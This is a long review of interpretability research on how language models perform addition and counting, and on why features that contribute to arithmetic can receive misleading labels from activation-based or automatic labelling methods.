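Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down most of the last-digit path and left the rough-size path largely intact. Haiku then answered 98 with high confidence. This looks like confirmation, because without the 6 the model might be using the 9 twice, and 9+9 ends in 8.

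By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should make the model use the 6 twice and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. That seems right, because one of the two predictions failed and the successful one was an interpretation made after the result was known. The unnatural negative values could also partly explain the exact digit.

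The tens digit is more informative because it stayed at 9 in both tests, as it should if a separate path computes the rough size. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two inputs instead weakened the size path inside the model, without disturbing the last-digit path.

Two other tests are consistent with this account. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely, perhaps because the predictions then depended mostly on the "near 92" features. All of these tests concern one sum, so they don't show how often the two paths separate this cleanly.

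### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar view by studying neurons. It examined Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic operations. The main results are for Llama 3 8B, with numbers up to 1,000 so that each answer was one token.

They first used activation patching to find which attention heads and MLPs mattered. They then kept those parts, replaced the activity of everything else with its average, and measured how much of the right answer's logit remained. The result was 0.96, on a scale where 0 is the logit with every part replaced and 1 is the full model's logit. This is not the share of sums the reduced model got right, and the test used only prompts that the full model had answered correctly.

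Next they looked inside the MLPs in the second half of the model. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the behaviour. For each important neuron, they plotted its activation against the two numbers in the prompt, and many of the plots had simple patterns. One neuron was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. On "226−68=", it slightly raised the logit of the correct answer, 158, and raised those of nearby numbers by similar amounts. Other neurons responded when the first number was even, or when the result had a certain remainder when divided by a particular number.

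Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. Each neuron follows a rough rule, and the model produces the right answer because enough rules support it. An automatic method matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. That figure is fairly generous, because a match needed only about 60% overlap and the researchers chose the types by looking at the neurons. The remaining 9%, nearly 300 neurons per operation, also matter for arithmetic, but the researchers recognised no pattern in them and nobody can yet describe what they contribute.

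To test the rules, the researchers zeroed all the neurons of one type and reran prompts where that rule should apply. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on prompts where the rule shouldn't apply. The model still got about two thirds of the affected prompts right because other rules still supported the answer.

They also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, so the errors don't seem to come from having too few rules. But the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was a little weaker. The difference was small, which suggests that for some sums the model only narrowly favours one answer over another.

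Although many neurons respond to several subjects, Arora and colleagues found that a behaviour can be described with about as few neurons as dictionary features. In Llama 3.1 8B, around 200 neurons were enough to account for almost all of the model's preference between singular and plural verbs.

### Where the accounts agree

All three accounts, whether based on waves, dictionary features or neurons, describe some parts of the model that track the size of the answer and others that track its remainder. Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, and that some of Haiku's features resemble the wave-like neurons in GPT-J.

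I think the dispute over whether models add with an algorithm or a set of rules of thumb is mostly about the level of description. A neuron that is active on every tenth sum follows a simple rule, and it is also part of a wave with a period of 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) provides good evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that split into groups by period. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at a certain period, and its output goes into the part of the residual stream that holds the wave with the same period. The same neurons also help with days and months.

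Even so, waves are probably not the whole mechanism in Llama. To change the answer by adjusting the waves, Feucht and colleagues had to make them ten times stronger than normal. Haiku also has features for numbers that start with 9 or with 95, which a few waves can't easily describe. But Ameisen and colleagues suggest that some of Haiku's less important, roughly periodic features could be dictionary artefacts.

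The accounts differ more clearly on the role of attention. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention performs much of the computation for the last digit. In GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, it mostly moves information to the last token, and the MLPs do the calculation. The evidence from Haiku doesn't resolve the difference, because its attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given. Fine-tuning may explain some of the difference, or the models may have learned different methods.

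### Why few features look like the answer

A correct sum comes from the combined influence of many features. According to Ameisen and colleagues, almost none of Haiku's addition features represent the full solution until the very last layers. An attribution list for "95" will therefore contain features such as "near 92" and "ends in 6", which a reader who doesn't know about the two paths could easily dismiss as mistakes.

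Other features may influence the model's answer without doing any part of the sum. Haiku has a feature that promotes "simple" numbers, including small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. It has no obvious connection with any particular addition, but it could still change the relative probability of two candidate answers.

A small influence from an unrelated feature might be enough to change an answer. For an invented example, suppose a model is adding 36 and 59. Its rough-size features add 4 to the logit of every number from 88 to 96 and 2 to the logits of numbers slightly further away, such as 85. Its last-digit features add 3 to the logit of every number ending in 5. The totals are then 7 for 95, 5 for 85 and 4 for 92, so the model is about seven times as likely to choose 95 as 85. If an unrelated feature adds 2.5 to the logit of 85 and nothing to the logit of 95, then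 85 becomes the most likely answer. This happens even though most of the calculation was right and the unrelated feature had no information about 36 or 59.

That feature would have no attribution to the logit of "95". To find it, a researcher would have to score features by their effect on the difference between the logits of "95" and "85".

A missing contribution can also change a digit. Feucht and colleagues took the part of Llama's activity that holds the sum in questions such as "What is six months after August?" and copied it into ordinary addition prompts. August is the eighth month, and 8 + 6 = 14, so the model should then answer 14. It often did, but the probability of 114 also rose, and 114 was sometimes the most likely answer. The researchers suggest this happens because questions about months never need a hundreds digit, so nothing in the copied activity ruled out the extra 100.

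In GPT-J, the most probable wrong answers are often 10 above or 10 below the right one. A small effect from an unrelated feature would therefore be more likely to change the tens digit than the last digit. But GPT-J makes many of these errors anyway, so an answer that is off by 10 is weak evidence that an unrelated feature influenced it.

Individual contributions can be misleading even when researchers measure them by intervention. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that setting some of GPT-J's neurons to their average activation raised the correct answer's logit on average but didn't improve accuracy. They suggest that the change helped some sums a lot and left others unaffected. From the average logit alone, a researcher might have concluded that those neurons were interfering with the arithmetic.

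## How do language models count?

When a model adds two numbers, most of what it has worked out about the sum ends up in the answer. But when it miscounts, researchers can often read the right count from its internal activity. How this happens depends on what the model is counting.

To write text with a fixed line width, a model has to keep track of how many characters are in the current line. Large models do this well, although they never output the number. To count the r's in "berry", a model has to count letters inside tokens, which it receives whole. Counting repetitions of one word or different items in a list avoids that difficulty, but models make characteristic mistakes on both.

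### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. One prompt has lines of up to 50 characters and ends with the 42-character line "element with atomic number 13, also called". Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would bring that line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new one. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

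Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. They look back to the previous newline and estimate about four characters for every token after it, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. No single head is very accurate, but the sum of their outputs is. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

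Haiku then has to store a number between 1 and about 150. It represents these counts along a curve that winds through six dimensions, which capture 95% of the variation between the average vectors for the 150 counts. If it used a straight line instead, the vectors for high counts would have to be enormous for neighbouring counts to stay distinguishable. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

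The dictionary splits this curve into ten features, each active over a range of counts. One covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65, so both are active on the word "called", and their relative strength shows where the count lies between them. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw only dozens of features vaguely about newlines, and couldn't tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The differences became clear once they tested the features on text they had wrapped at known widths.

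Nearby counts have similar vectors and more distant ones have opposed vectors, but because the curve is fitted into so few dimensions, counts that are even further apart become slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a kind of interference. It seems to do little harm here, because the softmax in attention suppresses weak matches.

Haiku then compares the count with the line width, which it stores at the newline tokens on a similar curve. An attention head attends most to the earlier tokens whose vectors best match a vector from the current token. Certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In a document with 50-character lines, the match is strongest when the count is a little under 50, and the head attends to the newline. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between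 a count and the matching width is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity between a count and the slightly larger width is close to 1. One of these heads alone couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can.

Finally, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature is a late one that is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for the approaching boundary and a feature for saying "aluminum". The "aluminum" feature influences the line break because whether the next word fits depends on its length, even though a
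metal would seem unrelated to starting a new line.

Two interventions together give good evidence that Haiku uses this representation, though the second was tested on only one prompt. Zeroing the six dimensions in an early layer made Haiku's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum prompt, the researchers replaced the average vector for the true count with those for other counts, which changed whether Haiku broke the line. Replacing only the part in the six dimensions was enough to do this.

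### Code symbols that disturb the count

In git diffs, which list changes to code, the string "@@" comes just before the content of a line. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend to the previous newline, but in git diffs they attend to "@@" instead. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. The heads then attended to both "@@" and the newline, which disrupted the prediction of a line break.

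They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same two places. The original probability of a newline was 79%. Most pairs lowered it moderately, but a newline remained the top prediction. A few pairs, including ">>" and "}}", disrupted the prediction much more, and most of those come from code or serve as delimiters. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads also tended to have larger effects.

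This is a fairly clear case of unrelated text changing a count. Of the five explanations, learned association fits best, because "@@" is a useful cue for where to start counting in a diff, and the model applied it in a sentence about metals. However, the evidence comes from a string in the prompt, not from a "git diff" feature that someone found on an attribution list and traced to the newline.

### The same heads in tweets and DNA

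In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences of a set length, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grew as the sentence approached that length. The vectors for current position and target length lay on aligned curves like those in Haiku.

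The model also used lengths that the prompt didn't state. After two strings of random characters of equal length, it predicted that a third string would be just as long. When the researchers replaced the activity at the end of the first two strings with activity from prompts that had shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end sooner.

To find out where else these heads count down, Dunefsky and colleagues searched 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chats for places where the heads' output resembled their output on the last words of a planned sentence. They found matches near the ends of DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, cells in text tables and tweets in news articles, and in a chat where a model was writing out the area of a circle to about 15 digits. The researchers picked these examples by hand, and a strong signal doesn't prove that the model used the heads in each case.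 But someone who labelled a unit like this from the passages that activate it most could easily call it "DNA sequences" or "tweets", and then be puzzled to find that it affects where a decimal ends.

It isn't clear how far the curves generalise. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for them in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. It reports one-dimensional curves for the depth of nested brackets and the column of a table, but none for the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary text. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the average vectors for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart. That separation alone could make the data look one-dimensional, which weakens the bracket result.

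### Letters in a word

Models seem to have much more trouble when they have to give the count as their answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 questions about how often a letter appears in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and most models did little better. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1 whatever the word, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the three numbers.

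Yet a probe could usually read the right count at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was less accurate at the final token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information had not reached that token. Datta and colleagues found no attention heads that specialised in moving it.

They also used the logit lens, which projects the activity at each layer onto the vocabulary, to see which answer was most probable at that point. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads in the last layer shifted about 9% of the probability away from the right answer, and that layer's MLP shifted another 8%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for almost all of the shift, about 7.5%.

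I think Datta and colleagues have only partly established that these components suppress the right answer. They ran this analysis on about 100 prompts that the models got wrong, so the wrong answer had to end up ahead of the right one. Part of the late change may just be the model converging on an answer. Activation patching gives some independent evidence of suppression, since one head in Qwen's last layer consistently made the right answer less likely, but the effect was small.

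### Ten apples

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B also answered 8 for every other length tested from 8 to 15.

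Probes could nevertheless decode the count from the three failing models with an R² of about 0.95 or higher in the late layers where the wrong answer appeared. Venkatesh traced each wrong answer to an MLP between 85% and 93% of the way through the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, this MLP was in layer 14, and the leading number in the logit lens changed from 12 before it to 8 after it.

Zeroing the MLP didn't fix the count. For ten apples the answer stayed at 8, and for twelve or fifteen it changed from 8 to 16, so the MLP had been replacing one wrong number with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the late MLP mattered more. Replacing its output with an average from lists of different words gave the right answers for nine and eleven apples, but 11 for ten apples.

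The probes are the weakest part of this study. Venkatesh trained them on 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions, and each extra apple made the prompt one token longer. The probes could therefore have detected prompt length, which a model might track without counting anything.

The answer also depended on what was repeated. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or the digit 0. Venkatesh concludes that the mistake comes from a learned association with lists of repeated words. That may be right, but the model may have answered 10 because 10 is written with a 1 and a 0, and it answered 9 for ten copies of the digit 7. Testing lists of digits at other lengths would show whether the model was counting them.

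### Different mistakes on the same lists

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models the same 1,300 questions about lists of 3 to 15 items. They found several patterns of mistakes, which suggests that the models don't all fail at counting for the same reason. The table shows four of the models. The last column is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 or 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 or 15.

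| Model | Accuracy on common words | Typical mistake | Even minus odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | a nearby even number | +40 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | often a nearby even number | +24 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | one of a few mid-sized numbers | +5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | too low | −24 points |

Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of the lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. The patterns can differ within a model family. Gemma 2 9B doesn't share the larger Gemma's preference for even numbers. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item, so long or unusual tokens don't explain the errors.

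When the models gave the wrong count, a probe on their final token still recovered the right one 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This is stronger evidence than the result with apples because these lists contained different words and the probes used 520 lists per model. But on Qwen 2.5 32B, probes trained on lists of up to ten items predicted about ten for longer lists, so they did not identify a general counter.

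Ait Hou and colleagues then reversed the output of a late MLP at half strength. This corrected 20 to 25% of the odd-length mistakes in two Qwen models but only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, although Gemma makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it also made 182 correct answers wrong while fixing 84, so the MLP seems to contribute something useful as well as the preference for even numbers.

Some of the preference existed before instruction tuning. On lists of common words, the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B was 47 points better on even lengths than on odd ones, and tuning widened the gap to 77 points. A search for a training statistic that would explain the favoured numbers found none.

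### From the count to a number token

A probe can read a count that has little effect on the model's output. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) examined this in Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models, mostly with questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. Probes could read the count almost perfectly, but when Qwen3-8B could answer only with a digit from 1 to 9, it chose the right one 14% of the time, which is close to guessing.

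Garcia compared the direction encoding the count with the output vectors for the digit tokens. The absolute cosine similarity never exceeded 0.032. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the count direction is about as unrelated to the digits as a random one. Adding more of it to the final vector would hardly favour any digit.

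The probes' readings and the model's answers should differ somewhat, because the probes read activity averaged over the places where the animals appear, whereas the model answers at the last token. Later layers could still convert the count into a digit, but two retraining experiments suggest that they mostly fail to. Retraining only the nine digit vectors raised accuracy to 61% when the model had to choose a digit, but lowered it from 7% to 0% when the model wrote freely. Retraining parts of the attention layers instead raised accuracy in free writing to 83%, so the model also has trouble moving the count to where it answers.

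*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how many identical items 205 larger models could count before most of their answers were wrong. The median limit was 50 and the highest was 627. Superficial changes to the text affected the limit a lot. One frontier model could count the letter "a" up to 89 with commas between the letters, but only up to 19 with section signs. Past the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, and some were off by exactly 100.

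Dai and Fan could read the count inside six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, at every depth they tested, most accurately in the early layers. Changing the count at the final token almost never changed the answer. But changing it at all the items, from the middle layers onward, shifted the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for every 1 they added to the count. In those three, later layers evidently use the count stored at the items, and the copy at the final token no longer affects the answer.

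The model outputs the answer through a different set of directions, which come to carry it over a few late layers. Transferring the activity in these directions from one prompt to another transferred the answer too, and removing that activity made the model lose the answer. The directions came to carry a number at nearly the same depth when the model copied it from the prompt or retrieved it, so Dai and Fan describe them as a general numeric output channel.

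A feature can also look unrelated to a count because its label is too narrow. If the feature helps to write numbers of every kind, it should have a high attribution to the count, even if its label mentions only prices or dates.

### Counting in writing

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes how they arrive at a count. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count short records scattered through long passages. Across twelve comparisons, written reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points on average. Without it, median accuracy in passages of 1,000 tokens fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

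When Qwen3-8B answers directly, some of its attention heads spread their attention over all the records, and the activity at different records is hard to tell apart. A simple classifier identified a record's position, such as third or fourth, only 46% of the time. When the model lists the records one by one, its heads attend to each in turn, and the same kind of classifier identified positions in the written list 98% of the time.

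The final answer then depends on the list. Zeroing the model's activity at the original records after it had written the list left accuracy at 97%, while zeroing its activity at the list reduced accuracy to 1%. The features behind the final number are therefore likely to come from the model's own reasoning, which may be a list of city names without any numbers.

The subject of the records also affected how the models represented the count. Shan and colleagues trained classifiers to read the final count from prompts about cities, then tested them on prompts about flowers. When the models answered directly, the classifiers' accuracy fell by 17 points for Qwen3-8B and 15 for Gemma-4-E4B. When the models wrote out their reasoning, it fell by 2 points for Qwen3-8B and did not fall for Gemma-4-E4B. So when these models answer directly, the activity that encodes the count partly depends on what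 they are counting. This makes a clean separation between number features and subject features less likely, though it doesn't show that a flower feature changes the answer.

Written reasoning doesn't help with every kind of counting. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in how far they could count identical items was zero. The word "apple" in the reasoning could refer to any of the apples, whereas a city name refers to one record in the passage. Lists of different items are easier to write out, and doing so helped a lot. When Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B had to enumerate the items first, they got about 98 to 100% right and their bias toward even numbers disappeared.

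### What attribution would find on a wrong count

A feature can encode the right count and be strongly active but still get a low gradient-times-activation score if the output barely depends on it. In an invented example, Llama-3.2-1B is asked to count ten apples and answers 8. A feature for "ten items" has an activation of 5, but the slope of the logit for "8" with respect to it is 0.02, so it scores 0.1. A feature for lists of repeated words has an activation of 2 and a slope of 1.5, so it scores 3.

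A ranked list of features for that answer might then put features for repeated words, a number the model often gives or the format of the prompt far above the count. The ranking would be correct, since those features would have produced the "8". Ablating one of them might still change nothing, as with the late MLP in Llama-3.2-1B, if other parts of the model promote the same number.

No study seems to have ranked features by their attribution to a wrong count, so this is an inference. Garcia's result supports it most directly, because a direction unrelated to the digit vectors can't have much direct effect on their logits. Dai and Fan's edits at the final token also support it, although an edit can change a logit without changing the answer. The inference is weaker for features at earlier tokens, where the count did affect the answer in three of Dai and Fan's six models. It also shouldn't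 apply when a model counts well, as Haiku does with line breaks. In that case, the researchers used the attribution graph to find the counting features.

Llama-3.2-3B would be a good model for a direct test because it answers 14 when the ten apples are separated by spaces and 10 when they are separated by commas. A researcher could compare the attribution lists for the two prompts to see whether the count features rank lower when the answer is wrong.

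## When is an unrelated-looking feature doing arithmetic?

A feature that helps with a calculation can seem out of place on an attribution list because its label describes the surrounding text, not the calculation. The best example so far is Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". It helps Haiku add 36 and 59 and also work out when an article about polymers was published.

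### A sum inside a citation

Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in a passage about making polymer meshes. The passage ends with a citation to the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, and Haiku has to predict the year, 1995. The journal began in 1960 with volume 1, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number:

1959 + 36 = 1995

The citation contains the 36 but not the 1959, which must come from what Haiku learned about the journal in training. The attribution graph for the year includes two groups of features that could supply it. One group responds to journals founded around 1960, and the other to journals founded in a year ending in 0. Both combine with five features that also appear in the graphs for plain sums. If a journal's founding year ends in 0, the previous year ends in 9, so the lookup feature receives both of its inputs, 6 and 9.

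Suppressing the lookup feature changed Haiku's prediction. The feature had only a weak direct effect on the year and acted mostly through later features for the sum and the output. Replacing it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" should make the year end in 8, since 9 + 9 = 18. With this replacement, Haiku predicted 1998, which would be the right year for volume 39.

If the original feature had only marked the text as a citation, we would have no reason to expect the swap to produce an 8. The test covers only one citation, but it is more convincing than the suppression tests on 36+59, where a simple explanation fit the last digit in only one of the two cases.

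The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements. Each measurement period lasts 38 or 39 minutes and the latest one starts at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45. The feature was also active in a revenue table, where costs rise from $26,880 to $35,820, an increase of $8,940 (Lindsey and colleagues give it as $8,970). It probably responds to the thousands, because 26 plus about 9 is 35. Lindsey and colleagues intervened only on the citation, so it isn't certain that Haiku uses the feature in the two tables.

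Arithmetic can also be hard to recognise when the result is only a step towards the answer. Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but when a multiplication remains, they also activate later features that use the 9 to reach 27. A researcher who knew only that these features promote "9" might be puzzled to find them among the features that influence "27".

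### Adding six to August

Number features can also be active on text that contains no digits. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and could instead move six steps round from August.

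They first looked for the place where the model combines the two inputs. They used an optimisation method to search the residual stream for small sets of directions where swapping the activity between two prompts would change the answer predictably. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but they could now swap the answer. The same layer also combined the inputs for weekdays, hours and plain addition. At the final token, where the model answers, the circle of months didn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25.

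The researchers then copied the activity for "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. This worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right.

Copying activity in the other direction, from month prompts into addition prompts, showed that the model has not yet converted the sum to a month at layer 18. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the copied activity led to different numbers. Even when Llama had named the wrong month, as with "twenty months after October" (a sum of 30), the copied activity produced the right sum in 63% of cases. So the model often adds correctly and then fails to find the month. This fits its overall accuracy, which was 100% when the sum was 12 or less and 55% when it was higher.

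The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 matter for all four tasks. The table shows accuracy after zeroing these neurons, and after zeroing every other neuron in that layer's MLP instead.

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons zeroed | All others zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| 1 to 12 months ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| 1 to 7 days ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
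| 1 to 24 hours ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The errors also fit the pattern expected if the neurons do arithmetic. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and zeroing only those two shifted probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

The account is less complete for weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from weekday questions into addition problems, the sums came out 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5. They have no good explanation for this. They also studied only one model, so other models may handle months differently.

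Dictionary features show a similar overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identified 87 features in Llama 3.1 8B that are active on addition, most of which closely match one of the 28 neurons. Ablating all 87 reduced accuracy on sums from 94% to 31%. At least 80 of them were also active in a sample of ordinary web text, so someone could easily label them from passages without sums.

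These studies began with features or neurons involved in addition and then looked at where else they were active. They show that a feature that does arithmetic can have strange-looking examples. A researcher puzzled by "religious texts" starts from the strange examples instead, and wants to know how often such a feature does arithmetic. This could be rare even if most addition features have strange examples, because a dictionary has far more features that have nothing to do with addition.

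### How automatic labels miss arithmetic

Dictionaries can have millions of features, so researchers often use language models to write the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded where each feature was active in 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, marking the active tokens and listing their activations. Llama wrote a short description of what the passages had in common.

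A feature's label depends heavily on the passages used to write it. Labels based only on the passages that activated the feature most strongly were concise and specific, but less accurate for passages that activated it weakly. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more of the feature's behaviour but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on Bible verses and 1 on the "=" sign of certain sums. The 40 passages with the strongest activations might all be Bible verses, which would give the label "religious texts". A sample from the whole range of activations might give "numbers and punctuation in various contexts". A researcher couldn't learn from either label which sums activate the feature. Even if the researcher noticed the weak activations on sums, they could be noise, since weak activations often have no clear meaning.

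Short passages can also leave out the context that explains a number. In the astronomical table, earlier rows give the reason to expect minute 45, but a 32-token passage probably wouldn't cover even one full row. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to do badly on features that depend on longer contexts. The *Polymer* citation is short enough to fit, but a model could write "academic citations" much more easily than a good label, which would require knowing when the journal began and noticing that the year is a sum.

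Most labels also describe the text that activates a feature, not its effect on the output. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of automatic labels. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. Similarly, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active on citations, astronomy and company accounts, which seem to have nothing in common, but it raises the logits of numbers ending in 5.

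Some automatic labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that is active on the word "Hates" in film titles and was labeled "third-person singular verbs". The feature wasn't active on text the researchers generated to fit that label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

### What label scores can show

It is hard to say how often labels leave out something important. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three experts to assess the labels of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Depending on the expert, 45 to 51% of the features had good labels. Another 5 to 9% had labels that missed a pattern in the passages, such as a shared word part or topic. Nearly all the rest, 43 to 46%, seemed to have no consistent pattern.

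These percentages are rough. Each expert fully classified only about 100 features by hand, and software extended their judgments to the rest with many mistakes. The experts also judged features only from text passages. An expert who saw a polymer citation next to a table of star positions and a revenue forecast might reasonably conclude that the feature had no pattern. Some features judged to have no pattern could therefore have a numerical role, but the study gives no way to estimate how many.

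Researchers often rely on automatic scores instead. In a typical test, a language model reads a feature's label and tries to predict which passages activate the feature. Kim and colleagues checked 233 features more carefully and found that a rule based on such scores had classified 58% of those with no consistent pattern as well explained.

The scores can also vary a lot for the same feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B with different random samples of passages. For three of the four scores, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. A high score for "religious texts" is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. Even a stable score wouldn't show that a feature helps with addition if the test passages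 contained no sums.

A feature that is inactive on most of the text its label describes may be a more useful warning sign. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated each feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

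Tian and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the features, and people who compared the passages mostly couldn't tell the new ones from the originals. But the features might also follow a rule that neither the people nor the language model noticed. For example, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 might be labeled "journal citations". It responds to two of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 6 with 9 and 9 with 6, so it would be active on about 2% of citations if last digits were evenly spread. The other 98% would look just as relevant to anyone who wasn't adding the numbers.

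### A grid of 10,000 sums

Researchers can study what a feature does during addition by running the model on every sum in a certain range. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activation on the "=" sign. An operand plot shows a feature's activation on each sum as the brightness of a point, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other.

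Different roles produce different patterns. The table shows what to expect from features that follow each rule exactly. Real features are usually less tidy.

| The feature is active when | Pattern in the plot | Number of sums |
|---|---|---|
| the first number ends in 6 | ten parallel lines across the plot | 1,000 |
| the sum ends in 5 | evenly spaced diagonal lines | 1,000 |
| one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | a regular grid of separate points | 200 |
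| the sum is from 88 to 96 | one diagonal band | 837 |
| the prompt is any sum | the whole plot is bright | 10,000 |

The second and third rows show how Ameisen and colleagues could catch mistakes in their labels. In ordinary text, a feature for sums ending in 5 and a feature for 6 plus 9 may both be active just before a number ending in 5, so a few passages might not distinguish them. On the grid, the second feature is inactive on sums such as 2+3 and 31+44, which rules out the broader label. The grid covers every possible input in its range, so it shows all of the feature's activity there, including weak activity that a list of the strongest passages would leave out.

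For the invented "religious texts" feature, a dark plot would mean that it isn't active on these sums. If the plot were equally bright everywhere, the feature might respond to the format of the prompt, but it couldn't help the model distinguish one sum from another. Regularly spaced points or diagonal lines would be good evidence that the feature responds to something numerical that isn't in its label.

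A pattern in the plot still doesn't prove that the feature helps with addition. Chapter and verse numbers are mostly small, so a feature for verse references might be most active when both numbers are small, without computing anything about their sum. A feature might also have a clear pattern that later layers don't use. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also looked at which numbers each feature directly promotes.

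The grid contains only additions of whole numbers, so a feature that is inactive on all 10,000 prompts could still affect other kinds of arithmetic. For the Bible-verse neurons in Llama, a grid of decimal comparisons would be more relevant, with the first number's digits after the decimal point on one axis and the second number's on the other. If the neurons responded to these digits in a regular way, "Bible verses" would be an incomplete label for them.

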